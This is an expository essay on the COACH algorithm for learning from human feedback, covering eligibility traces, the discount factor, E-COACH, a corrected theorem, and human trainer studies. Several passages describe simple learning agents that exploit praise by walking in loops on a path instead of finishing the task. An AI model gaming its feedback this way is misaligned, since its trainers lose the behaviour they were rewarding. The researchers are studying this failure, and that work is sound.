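4. It changes the policy using the selected trace: θ ← θ + αfe.

Summing feedback lets a trainer with only a few buttons express degrees of approval by pressing repeatedly. Two presses will rarely fall within the same 33-millisecond step, but presses in quick succession act on nearly the same trace, so their effects still add up. When the trainer presses nothing, only the traces change.

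The delay d accounts for human reaction time. People respond about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are judging. The robot's setting, d = 6, is 0.198 seconds, at the fast end of that range. Slower feedback is credited to the right action only because the trace still contains that action.

How far back the feedback reaches depends on λ, since an action that entered the trace n steps ago has a weight of λⁿ. The weight halves in 13.5 steps (about 0.45 seconds) when λ = 0.95, and in 6,931 steps (about 229 seconds) when λ = 0.9999. In the robot study, the trainer used the λ = 0.95 trace by pressing +1 or −1, and the λ = 0.9999 trace by pressing +4.

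The robot learned each of its behaviours in under two minutes, and after two minutes the slow trace still gives the first action 70% of its original weight. A single +4 therefore reinforces nearly everything the robot has done since training began, including actions that the trainer criticised. This is useful after a long correct sequence but risky if the sequence included mistakes.

The robot also used a different update, which followed the gradient of the chosen action's preference instead of the ratio ∇π/π. In the softmax example, this adds αf to the chosen action's preference and leaves the others unchanged, so praise for an action with probability 0.98 moves its preference by 0.3 instead of 0.006. MacGlashan and colleagues chose this variant because it lets trainers convey preferences faster. Without traces, its average update equals the original's if the feedback is an exact advantage,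 because the terms it leaves out average to zero. If the feedback is offset from the advantage, the two averages differ. Under this variant, a trainer who is generous to every action will strengthen whatever the robot already does most.

Traces create a similar problem, which is easier to see in a version of COACH that Shah and colleagues designed for mathematical analysis.

### The missing discount

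Shah and colleagues examined COACH under three kinds of feedback: the task's reward, a label for whether the action matches a target policy, and the advantage. They object that the original algorithm ignores the discount factor.

Shah and colleagues illustrate this with five states. The agent starts in the middle. Going left gives rewards of 4 and then 10, and going right gives 10 and then 0. Left is worth 4 + 10γ and right is worth 10, so left is better only when γ is above 0.6. At γ = 0.5, left is worth 9 and the agent should go right. But they argue that if the feedback is the reward, COACH behaves as if γ were 1, so it values left at 14 and right at 10, and goes left.

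This holds when the trace does not decay. If it decays, the second reward reaches the first choice multiplied by λ, so COACH compares 4 + 10λ with 10, and λ = 0.5 would give the right answer. The example is a case of λ differing from γ, and it also depends on the feedback being a raw reward. An advantage already includes the discount. For an agent that goes left and right equally often, it is −0.5 for left and +0.5 for right when γ = 0.5. Shah and colleagues accept that the original COACH should converge with advantage feedback, although their abstract lists advantage among the three types under which it can behave suboptimally.

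Their second objection applies whatever the value of λ. The policy gradient weights each state by d(s), so a decision made at step t should count γᵗ times as much as one made at the start. With γ = 0.9, step 10 should have a weight of 0.35, but COACH gives every step the same weight. MacGlashan and colleagues avoid this problem in their convergence claim by assuming that visits already follow d(s), but an agent that simply keeps acting does not visit states in those proportions.

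Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, reviewed eight popular policy gradient algorithms and found that all eight also omit this weighting and that only one of the papers mentions it. They proved that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function, and they constructed a task in which it leads to the worst possible policy.

In that task, a single parameter sets the probability of the first action in every state. Always taking the first action yields rewards of 1, −2 and 100, and always taking the second yields −1, 2 and −100. The discount factor is zero, so only the first reward should count, and the first action is better by 2. In the second state, the second action is better by 4 in immediate reward, but the correct weighting gives that state no weight. With equal weights, the larger difference in the second state outweighs the difference in the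 first. A trainer who gave perfect advantage feedback through COACH would therefore move the agent towards always taking the second action, the policy with the lowest return with or without discounting.

Zero is an extreme discount factor, but Nota and Thomas say similar examples exist for values of 0.99 or higher if the task is long enough. The example also needs states that share parameters, which happens whenever an agent generalises from one state to another or cannot tell two states apart. Both were true of the COACH paper's robot, which worked from features of a camera image.

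Omitting the weighting is much less serious without shared parameters. In *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) proved that exact average updates without the weighting still reach the best policy's value if each action in each state has its own softmax preference and training can start in any state. Omitting the weighting then only makes learning faster or slower, depending on the task. For policies in general, they found that the error in the direction of the update shrinks at least in proportion to 1 − γ. The omission therefore does little harm when there is little discounting, except in the long tasks that Nota and Thomas describe.

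### E-COACH

Episodic COACH, or E-COACH, puts the discount back. Shah and colleagues made three changes. The program counts the steps t since the start of the episode, it adds each action's ratio ∇π/π to the trace without any decay, and it multiplies each update by γᵗ:

θ ← θ + αγᵗfe

The trace resets to zero at the start of each episode. The algorithm uses only one trace and doesn't account for the trainer's reaction time, so it is more a tool for proofs and simulations than a replacement for Real-time COACH.

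The proof for reward feedback consists of adding up the same terms in a different order. Let gₜ be the ratio for the action at step t and fₜ the feedback for that action. The feedback at step t multiplies every ratio in the trace so far, which gives γᵗfₜ(g₀ + g₁ + … + gₜ). Collecting everything in the episode that multiplies one particular gₜ gives

γᵗgₜ × (fₜ + γfₜ₊₁ + γ²fₜ₊₂ + …)

If the feedback is the reward, the bracketed term is the discounted reward from step t onwards, and its average is Q. The γᵗ in front is the weight that COACH lacks. E-COACH therefore makes the same average update as REINFORCE, an older algorithm that waits for the episode to end and then credits each action with the discounted reward that followed it. In the five-state task at γ = 0.5, going left is credited with 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 9, and the agent learns to go right.

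Strictly, the calculation requires the policy to stay fixed during an episode, but E-COACH changes it after every step. The difference is small when the learning rate is small. Shah and colleagues rely on *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* to show convergence. They claim convergence to local optima or saddle points, which is a more careful claim than the COACH paper's. They also acknowledge that people do not typically give one-step rewards.

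**Advantage feedback.** An action's advantage already includes its long-term consequences, so an undecayed trace, which adds the advantages of later actions, would seem to count the future twice.

Given the choice at step t, the expected advantage at every later step is zero, because the agent draws each later action from its own policy and the advantages in any state average to zero over that policy. The bracket therefore reduces on average to A(sₜ,aₜ), which produces the correct gradient.

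Suppose the intermediate dog meets two identical forks in a row. Feedback at the second fork averages zero, so it does not bias what the dog learns about the first. But it adds noise, because on one walk in five the dog makes a mistake at the second fork and the criticism also counts against its choice at the first.

The cancellation requires an average of exactly zero, so adding an offset is no longer harmless in E-COACH. If a trainer gives the correct advantage plus 2 points of encouragement at every step, the extra points have no average effect in the basic update. In E-COACH they accumulate along the trace exactly as a reward of 2 per step would, so longer routes receive more of them. Suppose the bowl is worth 10, γ = 0.9, the short path takes four steps and the detour takes eight.

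| Route | Discounted value of the bowl | Discounted encouragement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short path, 4 steps | 7.29 | 6.88 | 14.17 |
| Detour, 8 steps | 4.78 | 11.39 | 16.17 |

The extra praise makes the detour the better choice, and walking in circles would be better still. The advantage model was supposed to rule out this positive reward cycle, but it returns whenever the trainer praises slightly too much. The problem is milder with Real-time COACH's fast trace, which connects only actions a second or two apart, but nearly as severe with its slow trace. Feedback equal to Q, which MacGlashan and colleagues also allow in the basic update, fails in a long trace because it likewise does not average to zero.

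With policy labels, the third type of feedback, the trainer has a target policy in mind and gives 1 for an action that matches it and 0 for any other. Shah and colleagues treat the labels as the rewards of a second task with the same states and actions. An agent that always matches the target earns a discounted return of 1 + γ + γ² + …, and every mismatch removes a term, so the target is the best policy for the second task.

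That argument assumes that the task never ends. If reaching the bowl ends the walk, the labels stop too. With γ = 0.9, a dog four steps away collects 3.44 by following the target policy. It collects 6.16 if it takes three correct steps and then steps back and forth in front of the bowl forever, because every second step is correct. When MacGlashan and colleagues gave similar feedback in simulation to Q-learning, a standard reward-maximising algorithm, it avoided finishing the task. E-COACH did well with labels in the grid world that Shah and colleagues tried, but their proof does not guarantee this for tasks that end at a goal. Giving 0 for a correct action and −1 for a wrong one would fix the argument, because the target policy would then score 0 and every departure from it would score less.

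### The error in Theorem 2

The proof for labels depends on a more general result, Theorem 2, which bounds how much an agent can lose by training on a substitute task. The theorem assumes that every policy that is optimal for the substitute is also optimal for the real task. The distance δ between the learned policy and an optimal one is the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities, with each state weighted by d(s), its discounted weight under the optimal policy. The loss in the real task is at most Wδ, where W is the larger of |V*| and |V_min|, and V* and V_min are the highest and lowest values any policy can have in the starting state.

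The theorem assumes that E-COACH gets close to the best policy for the substitute task. This is a substantial assumption for policies with shared parameters, because the earlier proof guarantees only a local optimum or a saddle point. The bound is wrong even when the assumption holds.

The proof changes the optimal policy into the learned one a step at a time and adds up the losses. Each step needs an upper limit on Q in the state the agent has reached, and the proof uses W. But values in later states can exceed any value at the start, because values at the start discount rewards that are still some steps away.

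A three-step task shows the failure. The agent has no choice in the first two steps and receives no reward. At the third step, it chooses between a correct action with reward 1 and a wrong action with reward 0, and then the task ends. With γ = 0.5, the best value at the start is 0.5² × 1 = 0.25 and the worst is 0, so W = 0.25. Suppose the learned policy picks the wrong action with probability 0.1.

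The actual loss is 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025. Both action probabilities differ from the optimal ones by 0.1, and the state has a discounted weight of 0.25, so δ = 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. The theorem's bound is 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125, half the actual loss.

Defining W as the largest absolute Q-value of the learned policy over all states and actions makes every step of the proof valid. On this path the largest value is 1, at the final choice, so the bound becomes 0.05, which is safely above the loss. The new bound is looser, but it still goes to zero as the learned policy approaches the optimal one, which is all the argument about labels requires.

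## The dog-training experiment: the same step after different histories

The convergence result assumes a kind of feedback that people may not give. To find out what feedback they do give, MacGlashan and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog that was secretly following a script. At the end, everyone judged the same step from the same cell, but the dog's earlier behavior had differed between workers.

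### Three histories, one final walk

The dog had to cross a grid to a yellow goal cell as fast as possible without entering any green cells, which represented the flowerbed. Before they began, participants learned that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and saw examples of all three. A bad dog walked straight through the green. An alright dog moved left, up, then to the goal, which avoided the green but took longer than necessary. A good dog took the shortest route that avoided the green.

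After every step, participants gave feedback on a slider labeled with several levels of reward (praise and treats) and punishment (scolding and a mild electric shock). MacGlashan and colleagues coded the responses from −50 to 50, with "Do Nothing" at zero. The slider started in the middle each time, so participants had to move it to express any opinion.

Each participant trained the dog for three episodes, all from the same starting cell. In the first two, one group saw bad behavior, another saw alright behavior and the third saw good behavior. In the final episode, every group saw the alright behavior, regardless of the feedback they had given. The researchers compared the groups' feedback on the first step of that episode, a move to the left.

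| Group | First two episodes | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Test against zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 | Z = 1.71, p < 0.05 (one-sided) |
| Steady | Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 | Z = −3.15, p < 0.01 (two-sided) |
| Degrading | Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 | Z = −2.33, p < 0.05 (one-sided) |

The last column gives the results of Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, which check whether a group's responses tend to fall on one side of zero. A Kruskal–Wallis test comparing all three groups at once also showed a difference (p < 0.01). In pairwise Mann–Whitney tests with a correction for multiple comparisons, the improving group differed from each of the other two (p < 0.01 for both), but the steady and degrading groups did not differ significantly.

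The effect is large. The means of the improving and steady groups are 28.1 points apart, or about 1.2 standard deviations. If the responses followed bell curves, a randomly chosen trainer from the improving group would give the step a higher score than one from the steady group about 80% of the time. The means of the improving and degrading groups are about 0.96 standard deviations apart.

The improving group's responses were far from a bell curve, though. The median was 24, about halfway up the praise side of the scale, but the mean was only 9.8. If half the group gave roughly 24 or more, the other half must have averaged about −4 or less. So some trainers criticised the detour even though their dog had just stopped walking through the green.

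The finding that trainers praised the improving dog is also the least certain of the results, with a Z of 1.71 and a one-sided p of 0.044. A two-sided test would have given a p of about 0.09. The one-sided test is defensible because MacGlashan and colleagues had predicted the direction and planned the test in advance. Still, the evidence that the groups differed is much stronger than the evidence that the average trainer praises this kind of improvement.

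The paper does not give the number of participants in each group, but we can estimate it roughly because Z in a signed-rank test is close to the mean divided by the standard deviation, multiplied by the square root of the group size. This gives about 15 people in the improving group, 18 in the steady group and 20 in the degrading group. The samples are small, and each person contributed one response.

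### How well the advantage model fits

Suppose a trainer can learn the dog's policy from two episodes and then compares the detour with that policy. With the values from the garden (0 for the flowers, 4 for the detour and 10 for the short path), the feedback should be 4 for the improving dog, 0 for the steady dog and −6 for the degrading dog. Nobody knows how many slider points correspond to one unit of value, so only the signs and order of these predictions can be tested.

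The change of sign is consistent with policy-dependent feedback, since a trainer who judged the action by a fixed standard would have given it the same feedback after every history. Fatigue cannot explain the result, because every trainer was in their third episode.

The steady group's feedback does not fit the advantage account. The dog in this group had taken exactly this step at the start of both earlier episodes, so the step was no better or worse than usual and its advantage was zero. The feedback slider also started at zero, but this group's average feedback was the most negative of the three.

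The average feedback also contradicted the model's prediction that trainers criticise a habitual mistake less than a rare one. It was −18.3 for the habitual mistake and −10.8 for the rare one.

With so few people, that reversal could easily be chance. If the guessed group sizes are right, the data are compatible with the degrading group being anywhere from about 8 points harsher than the steady group to about 23 points milder. The observed difference of 7.5 points is a third of a standard deviation, and an experiment would need about 145 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size. The steady group's negative feedback is harder to attribute to chance, because that group differed from zero more clearly than either of the others.

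The model predicts harsher feedback for the degrading dog than for the steady dog, even if participants, who had seen only one step, expected the degrading dog to turn round and take the short path after all. Suppose the bowl is worth 10, γ = 0.9 and the short path takes four steps, which makes it worth 7.29 at the start. Moving left and then back makes the path six steps long, worth 5.90, so the lapse lowers the value by only 1.39. A trainer who expected the dog to recover would criticise it gently, but that is still harsher than the feedback predicted for the steady dog, whose step has an advantage of exactly zero.

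The same reasoning raises a question about why the improving group praised the move to the left. An action's advantage depends on the dog following its usual policy afterwards, and participants had only seen this dog head straight for the goal through the green. If it did that from the next cell too, the move might only have lengthened the walk. The praise makes sense if participants recognised the start of the "alright" route from the examples and concluded that the dog had changed its policy. They would then have been comparing the dog's new policy with its old one, which differs from comparing one action with one policy, although the two comparisons happen to have the same sign here.

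On average, COACH's basic update depends only on how feedback differs between actions in the same state. The dog experiment did not measure this difference, because everyone judged the same action. The results show that feedback for this action changed with the dog's history, but not whether feedback for the other routes would have changed too. If it would have changed by the same amount, the steady group's harshness would make no difference to the average update. If participants were harsher only about the detour, the dog would learn to avoid it faster.

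The participants may have been better teachers in one respect than a trainer whose feedback exactly matched the advantage, since that trainer would give no feedback to a dog that always took the detour. Criticism at least makes a dog that nearly always takes the detour more likely to try something else.

The result is a more direct problem for the methods that COACH was meant to replace. Advise, for example, treats feedback as a label. It would have labeled the detour right based on feedback from the typical trainer of an improving dog, and wrong based on feedback from the typical trainer of a steady dog, even though both trainers wanted the same route.

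Bahrpeyma concludes from the policy-dependent view of feedback that any training signal defined relative to the learner's current competence is "closer to an advantage than to a stationary reward". The dog experiment is good evidence that human trainers' feedback is not a stationary reward. It is weaker evidence that the feedback is an advantage, because the advantage model's most exact prediction was that one group's feedback would be zero, and that group's feedback clearly differed from zero.

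### Other explanations

Several other kinds of trainer would also give more positive feedback to the improving dog. The second and third rows of the table apply the garden's values to two of them. For comparison, the first row shows the advantage model, and the fourth shows a trainer who judges only against the best route. The table also includes the observed means in slider points.

| What the trainer compares the detour with | Improving | Steady | Degrading |
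|---|---|---|---|
| The dog's earlier behaviour | 4 | 0 | −6 |
| The progress the dog should have made by now | 2 | −3 | −6 |
| The best route, plus 10 points for any improvement | 4 | −6 | −6 |
| The best route | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| Observed mean | 9.8 | −18.3 | −10.8 |

**Disappointment.** The second row describes a trainer who expects two episodes of feedback to have had some effect. In the table, this trainer expects a bad dog to take the detour half the time by now, and an alright dog to take the short path half the time. The expected values are 2 for the bad dog and 7 for the alright dog, so the detour earns the bad dog 4 − 2 = 2 and the alright dog 4 − 7 = −3. This explains why participants criticised a dog that did no worse than before. It doesn't explain why they were, if anything, gentler with the dog that got worse, unless they were also willing to forgive a good dog its first mistake.

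Feedback from the first two episodes would help show what trainers in the steady group were reacting to. If they grew harsher each time the dog repeated the detour, they were probably reacting to its failure to learn. If they were equally harsh from the start, they probably just thought the detour was wrong. MacGlashan and colleagues report only the feedback from the final episode.

A trainer who considers the detour wrong but rewards any visible improvement would praise the improving dog and criticise the other two equally. The significance tests fit this pattern, since only the improving group differed from the others. This trainer's feedback depends on the learner's policy, as MacGlashan and colleagues claim, but it is not an advantage because it doesn't get harsher as the dog's previous behaviour gets better.

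Participants may have praised the detour because it contrasted with what they had just seen. After two walks through the green, almost any other route looks good, so they may have adjusted their use of the slider to the range of behaviour they had seen, without forming any view of this dog's policy. Because the dog behaved identically in both earlier episodes, the design cannot separate a trainer who remembers its last walk from one who has learned its general habits. Having a different dog do the trampling could test the contrast explanation. If participants then praised the detour just as much, the praise would have little to do with the learner's own policy.

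In the instructions, the researchers told participants how good their dog was, so participants did not have to work it out themselves. They also showed them the three kinds of behaviour side by side, labelled "bad", "alright" and "good", which encourages comparison. Someone who has been told that their dog is bad, and then sees it behave like the "alright" example, knows that it has improved. The labels matched the dogs' behaviour in the first two episodes, so either the label or the behaviour could have produced the effect. It would be useful to test each without the other.

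No direct replication of the experiment seems to have been published. One would be useful because later work often relies on the result, which is based on one step in one grid by a dog that always started in the same place. Single responses are also a noisy measure. *Pref-GUIDE* plotted the behaviour of agents in three games against the ratings of each of its 50 evaluators and found no clear relationship for most evaluators. Such noise would tend to hide a difference between groups, so it makes the large gap in the dog experiment more impressive but the exact averages less trustworthy.

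### Whether people notice that a policy has changed

Real trainers have no label showing how good the learner is, and its improvement is usually much less obvious than a switch from one fixed route to another. Trainers can only adjust their feedback to the learner's policy if they notice the policy changing.

People notice progress when they watch an agent learn from scratch. In an experiment in *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), observers watched robots at three stages of learning in two tasks and rated their progress. The ratings rose steadily in both tasks. Observers first thought that one robot was learning faster than the other and later thought the opposite, which matched the robots' actual learning curves. This reversal is better evidence than the rise in ratings, because people who simply assumed that practice helps would have had no reason to change their ranking.

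Judging how much an individual learner has changed is harder. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019), trainers rated a scripted dog's ability very accurately. They rated its day-to-day improvement much less accurately, with average correlations of 0.44 and 0.49 in two experiments.

The learners in both of those studies mostly got better. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied what happens when feedback can also make an agent worse. They recruited 280 participants through the online platform Prolific to work with an agent that moved around a grid collecting coloured balls. The agent gained 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for stepping into lava and 0.1 for each step.

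In each of five rounds, a participant watched the agent, marked the actions they disagreed with, and gave the actions they would have preferred. The program then selected from a small bank of policies trained in advance, choosing the one that best matched all the corrections so far. Matching the corrections did not guarantee a higher score, and the researchers told participants that an update could make the agent better or worse.

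Three groups then saw the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. One group saw them on the board where they had just given feedback, another on a random board, and the third on a board the program chose because the two policies' scores differed most there. A control group got only a notice that the agent had changed, and the update went ahead automatically. In that group, 74% of updates improved the agent's score on the feedback board, and 65% improved its average score over a fixed set of 18 boards.

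Solomon and colleagues counted a choice as correct if the participant kept the policy with the better average over the 18 boards. When the update had failed to improve that average, participants who saw the feedback board chose correctly 42.0% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance, while those who saw the high-contrast board chose correctly 72.7% of the time. When the update had improved the average, the two groups performed about equally well.

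Solomon and colleagues attribute the low figure to a tendency to assume that feedback always helps. That is probably part of the explanation, but the feedback board could also be misleading. In the control group, the share of updates that helped on the feedback board was 9 percentage points higher than the share that helped on average. At least 9 of every 35 updates that failed to help overall must therefore have improved the agent on the board where the participant had corrected it. A participant who watched that board carefully could have preferred the new policy because of a real improvement there, even though the policy was no better overall.

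Participants did not seem to realise this. Those who saw the feedback board gave the highest ratings, 5.06 out of 7, when asked whether the demonstrations helped them see how their feedback had changed the agent. The high-contrast group gave 4.55, although its members were much better at rejecting bad updates. Their agents also had a higher average final score than the control group's, 9.77 against 8.11.

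In the dog experiment, every walk started from the same cell and the three routes were easy to tell apart. These conditions are closer to the high-contrast board than to ordinary training. A learner's history may well affect feedback less when the change in behaviour is subtle or appears only in situations the trainer rarely sees. A trainer who sees the agent improve in one situation may also raise their standard in all the others, where the agent has not improved.

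A habit of assuming improvement would also help explain the steady group. Trainers who expect their feedback to work will overestimate a dog that hasn't changed, and its usual behaviour will then fall short of their estimate. Solomon and colleagues asked participants for corrections and a choice between policies, rather than the praise and criticism used in the dog-training experiment, but the disappointed trainer in the table would have to be similarly optimistic.

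More time with the learner may not fix the problem. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) examined how well people judge a language model whose behaviour drifts during a conversation. Some users saw a visualization of the model's internal activity. Those who didn't became more confident but no more accurate at judging the model's behaviour over the whole interaction. These users weren't training the model, and a chatbot's drift differs from a dog's progress. But if trainers are similar, they could grow more confident in their feedback while comparing the learner with a policy it doesn't have.

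## Why feedback fades as the learner improves

People who train an agent for a long time often give less feedback at the end than at the start. They may praise the same step less, respond to fewer steps, or stop responding once the learner performs well (feedback extinction). By itself, the advantage model predicts only that they will praise the same step less.

Fading has other possible causes. Trainers may get tired or bored, whatever the learner does. They may stop because the learner is good enough. They may also cut back on purpose, to wean the learner off praise that it won't always get.

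These explanations differ most clearly on what happens when a good learner makes a mistake. If the expert dog in the garden tramples the flowers, the advantage model predicts feedback of −9.84, the harshest in the example. A tired trainer may not react, and a satisfied trainer may overlook a single mistake. A trainer who is weaning the dog has cut back only on praise, so they still scold the dog as usual.

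Studies also differ in the kind of fading they can detect. If participants must set a slider after every step, their praise can weaken, but they can't skip a response. If they press a key only when they want to, researchers can count how often they respond but usually learn less about how strongly they approve.

### Praise for walking in circles

The best measurements of the size of praise come from 2015 experiments by Ho and colleagues, which were designed to test whether people use praise as an incentive for the learner to collect or as information that an action was right. Only a trainer who uses praise as an incentive has to avoid positive reward cycles, because a learner that treats praise as information has no reason to keep walking in a loop.

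A virtual dog started in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid and had to reach a house in the top right. The path ran up the left side and along the top, and the other four squares were garden. In the first experiment, 39 people watched 24 dogs make one move each. They judged each move on a slider from −1 (a mild electric shock) to +1 (treats), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between.

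The researchers then added up each person's feedback for six moves that form a loop: up, up, right, down, down, left. The first three are correct steps along the path, and the rest take the dog through the garden and back to the start. The total averaged 1.20 and was positive for 36 of the 39 people. When asked, 35 of the 39 also said the dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to no feedback at all.

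Seventeen people praised correct moves and criticised incorrect ones. Another 17 praised almost any step that kept the dog on the path, even a step away from the house, so the dog could have earned their praise by walking back and forth. Only one person gave feedback suited to a learner that maximises reward.

This is strong evidence that people don't use praise as an incentive, but weaker evidence against the advantage model. Advantage feedback rules out net praise for the loop only if the learner's policy stays the same. The 24 dogs were separate and had no history, so participants had no policy to compare each move with. Someone who imagined each dog as a beginner at that step might have praised every correct move.

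The slider mixed physical rewards with words, which might have confounded the result, so Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 more people for their 2019 paper. Half used a purely physical scale, from a shock to a biscuit, and half a purely verbal one, from a harsh scolding to strong praise. In the physical group, 36 of 40 people gave net positive feedback to at least one loop, as did 35 of 40 in the verbal group.

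Fading could solve the problem of loops. If praise for the correct steps shrinks enough once the dog has mastered them, the scolding for the garden will outweigh it.

### Praise for a perfect dog

The second experiment tested this by having 37 people train the scripted dog for eight days. The dog made no mistakes on days 6 and 7, and on day 8 it walked the loop.

From day 3 to day 8, trainers reduced their praise for the correct steps before the last one by about 0.034 a day. But on day 8 it was still about 0.65, above the 0.5 mark for "Good dog!". The loop received 0.67 on average, and 24 of the 37 trainers gave it net praise.

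A pure advantage model does not easily explain the praise on day 8. If a dog always takes the correct step, the advantage of that step is zero, so a trainer who gave exact advantages would have moved the slider back to "doing nothing" by then.

Trainers might have kept praising the dog because they didn't realise it was now perfect. Their ratings correlated closely with its scripted behaviour (0.93 for ability and 0.85 for improvement), but a trainer who rated the perfect dog at 80% could still have produced a high correlation.

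The figure for improvement is also in doubt, because Ho and colleagues reported only 0.44 when they reanalysed data from the same 37 people for the 2019 paper. They averaged the correlations differently, but the new method usually raises an average slightly, so it is unlikely to explain the drop.

A longer version of the experiment, with 41 new participants, gave trainers more time to notice the dog's improvement. The dog improved over four days and then made no mistakes for seven. Average praise per correct step started near 0.89, fell by about 0.047 a day, and was still 0.43 on day 12, when the dog walked the loop. The average total for the loop was now 0.19, not significantly different from zero. Since the three correct steps received roughly 1.3 in total, the other three must have received about -1.1.

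We can estimate how much of the remaining praise comes from caution. Suppose a trainer judges the chance of a mistake from all the walks so far, adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure as a caution against jumping to conclusions (Laplace's rule). If praise is proportional to that chance, the trainer should still give about half of the original praise at the end of the shorter experiment and about two-fifths at the end of the longer one. Participants still gave about four-fifths in the shorter experiment and about half in the longer one. Caution therefore explains a good deal of the remaining praise, especially in the longer experiment, but probably not all of it.

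The extra perfect days seem to have reduced praise even though the dog's policy had stopped changing. Growing trust in the dog would explain that, but so would tiredness or weaning. Ho and colleagues suggested that some participants were trying to "wean" the dog off rewards, and the instructions gave them a good reason to. Participants expected the dog to do the task on its own three times after training, and they believed that their bonus depended on how well it did.

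The average may also hide differences between trainers. In the first experiment, 79% of responses were very close to one of the slider's five marked points, and there was no mark between praise and doing nothing. An average of 0.43 could therefore mean that most trainers still said "Good dog!" while a few had stopped. Plotting each trainer's responses day by day would show whether individuals gave weaker praise or fewer of them gave praise at all.

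Praise that continues after the learner has improved does little harm in basic COACH, but its effect can add up when eligibility traces reach back over many steps.

In a third set of experiments, Ho and colleagues replaced the script with programs that learned from the feedback. Each of the three experiments had 180 people, and each person trained one of six programs for ten game days. Four programs chose actions to get as much praise as possible, and the other two treated feedback as evidence of which actions were correct. People successfully trained those two. The first four learned to stay on the path but often walked up and down it instead of entering the house.

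None of the three experiments found a significant difference in how fast trainers cut their praise for learners that exploited it and learners that did not. The two kinds of learner ended up with different policies, so the rates should have differed if praise depended closely on the learner's policy. With only 30 people per program, though, the experiments could have missed a small difference.

One result does fit the advantage model. In the first of these experiments, people gave slightly more praise for correct steps to the praise collectors that planned ahead than to those that learned only by trial and error. The planners were also the hardest to teach the whole task. Ho and colleagues interpret the extra praise as people persisting with an ineffective strategy, but the advantage model also predicts it, because a correct step is a bigger improvement for an unreliable dog than for a reliable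 one.

### How often people respond

Satisfaction should matter most to people who think they are teaching. Someone who comments on a recording isn't trying to get the learner to any particular standard, so good performance gives them no reason to stop commenting. Knox, Glass and colleagues used this difference in a Tetris study, *How humans teach agents* (2012). They told 27 students that the program was learning from their feedback and told another 30 that they were critiquing a recording. The program, a TAMER agent, actually learned from both groups.

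The two groups of teachers gave feedback about equally often over 720 moves, contrary to the researchers' leading hypothesis that teachers would respond much less once the program played reasonably well. A statistical comparison favoured "no difference" in feedback frequency by 4.67 to 1. The programs the two groups trained also performed similarly.

This counts against satisfaction as the explanation, though the instructions may have hidden its effect. The researchers asked students to press a key whenever the program made a good or bad move, and the students responded to a high proportion of moves. For the next experiment, the researchers changed the wording to "If you feel it is necessary", and feedback became less frequent even though the program was nearly the same. How often people respond depends partly on what they think the experimenter wants.

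The second experiment nearly tested what happens when a trained agent gets worse. In one group of 30 people, the program chose worse moves when the trainer gave feedback less often. The latest move counted for about 80% of the frequency measure, so a single move without feedback made bad moves more likely. For another 30 people, the program chose worse moves in response to the silences of a trainer in the first group rather than their own. For a third group of 19, the program always played the move it rated highest.

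Bad moves should bring feedback back if people stopped giving it because the program was good enough or its moves were no better than usual, but not if they stopped because they were tired. Across the whole sample, the three groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback. Knox and colleagues then looked only at people who had trained the program to clear more than ten lines a game, since deliberate mistakes don't stand out when a program already plays badly. Among these trainers, the program that reacted to silence drew more feedback than the one that always played its best move, but only at marginal significance (p < 0.1).

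That filter also makes the comparison less fair. It kept 16 of the 19 people whose program always played its best move, but only 10 of 30 in each of the other groups, partly because it removed both members of a matched pair if either failed. People who managed to train a misbehaving program may have been more persistent, and persistent people probably give more feedback. The extra feedback didn't help the programs, and in the full sample those that misbehaved ended up playing worse.

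In every group of both experiments, positive feedback outweighed negative feedback. If feedback equalled the advantage, the two would cancel out over the learner's own moves. Trainers would produce this surplus if they added a steady amount of encouragement or were slow to notice that the learner had improved.

*Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, gives the clearest account of trainers who stop giving feedback. The agent, also called Cobot, operated in a text-based online community and had nine possible actions, such as introducing two users, commenting on the mood in the room, or staying silent. Over five months in 2000, it took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, so only about one action in twenty drew any response. Most users soon lost interest, and 218 of the 254 gave feedback 20 times or fewer.

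Isbell and colleagues argued that the average reward fell over the five months partly because Cobot was improving, although a falling reward would normally mean that a learning program was getting worse. Cobot learned the clear preferences of two of its most dedicated trainers, User M and User S, who then gave feedback less often. According to the researchers, people who were satisfied with Cobot no longer felt the need to reward its correct actions or punish an occasional mistake.

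The advantage model can explain why satisfied users would give less feedback on correct actions, but not why they would ignore mistakes. It predicts the strongest criticism for a good learner's rare mistakes. If satisfied users really let mistakes pass, they were behaving like trainers who accept performance that is good enough.

The policy that Cobot learned for User M chose a word game called a roll call 99% of the time, up from 11% at the start, when every action was equally likely. The chance of choosing something else had fallen from 0.89 to 0.01, so an advantage trainer would have had almost no feedback left to give. For User S, the favourite action reached only 38%, and the chance of choosing something else fell from 0.89 to 0.62. Praise from an advantage trainer would have shrunk by about 30% if the value of the alternatives hadn't changed. User S became quieter anyway, and satisfaction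 or boredom explains that more easily. The comparison is rough, because Cobot combined the preferences of everyone in the room and User S never saw it follow exactly the policy learned for them.

Users may have given less feedback because they were bored. Isbell and colleagues reported that users valued novelty and that a popular feature could become irritating. Their logs do not show whether users were satisfied or had lost interest, and neither do simple feedback counts from other settings, including Minecraft.

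If trainers stop because they think they have finished, showing them new information about the agent should keep them going. Li, Whiteson and colleagues tested this in *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*. Over the internet, 51 people trained a TAMER agent to play Tetris, as often as they liked for a week. One group saw a bar chart of the lines the agent had cleared in each game. Another saw a chart of the agent's uncertainty about each move, which was high if the agent had received no feedback in similar situations. A control group saw neither chart.

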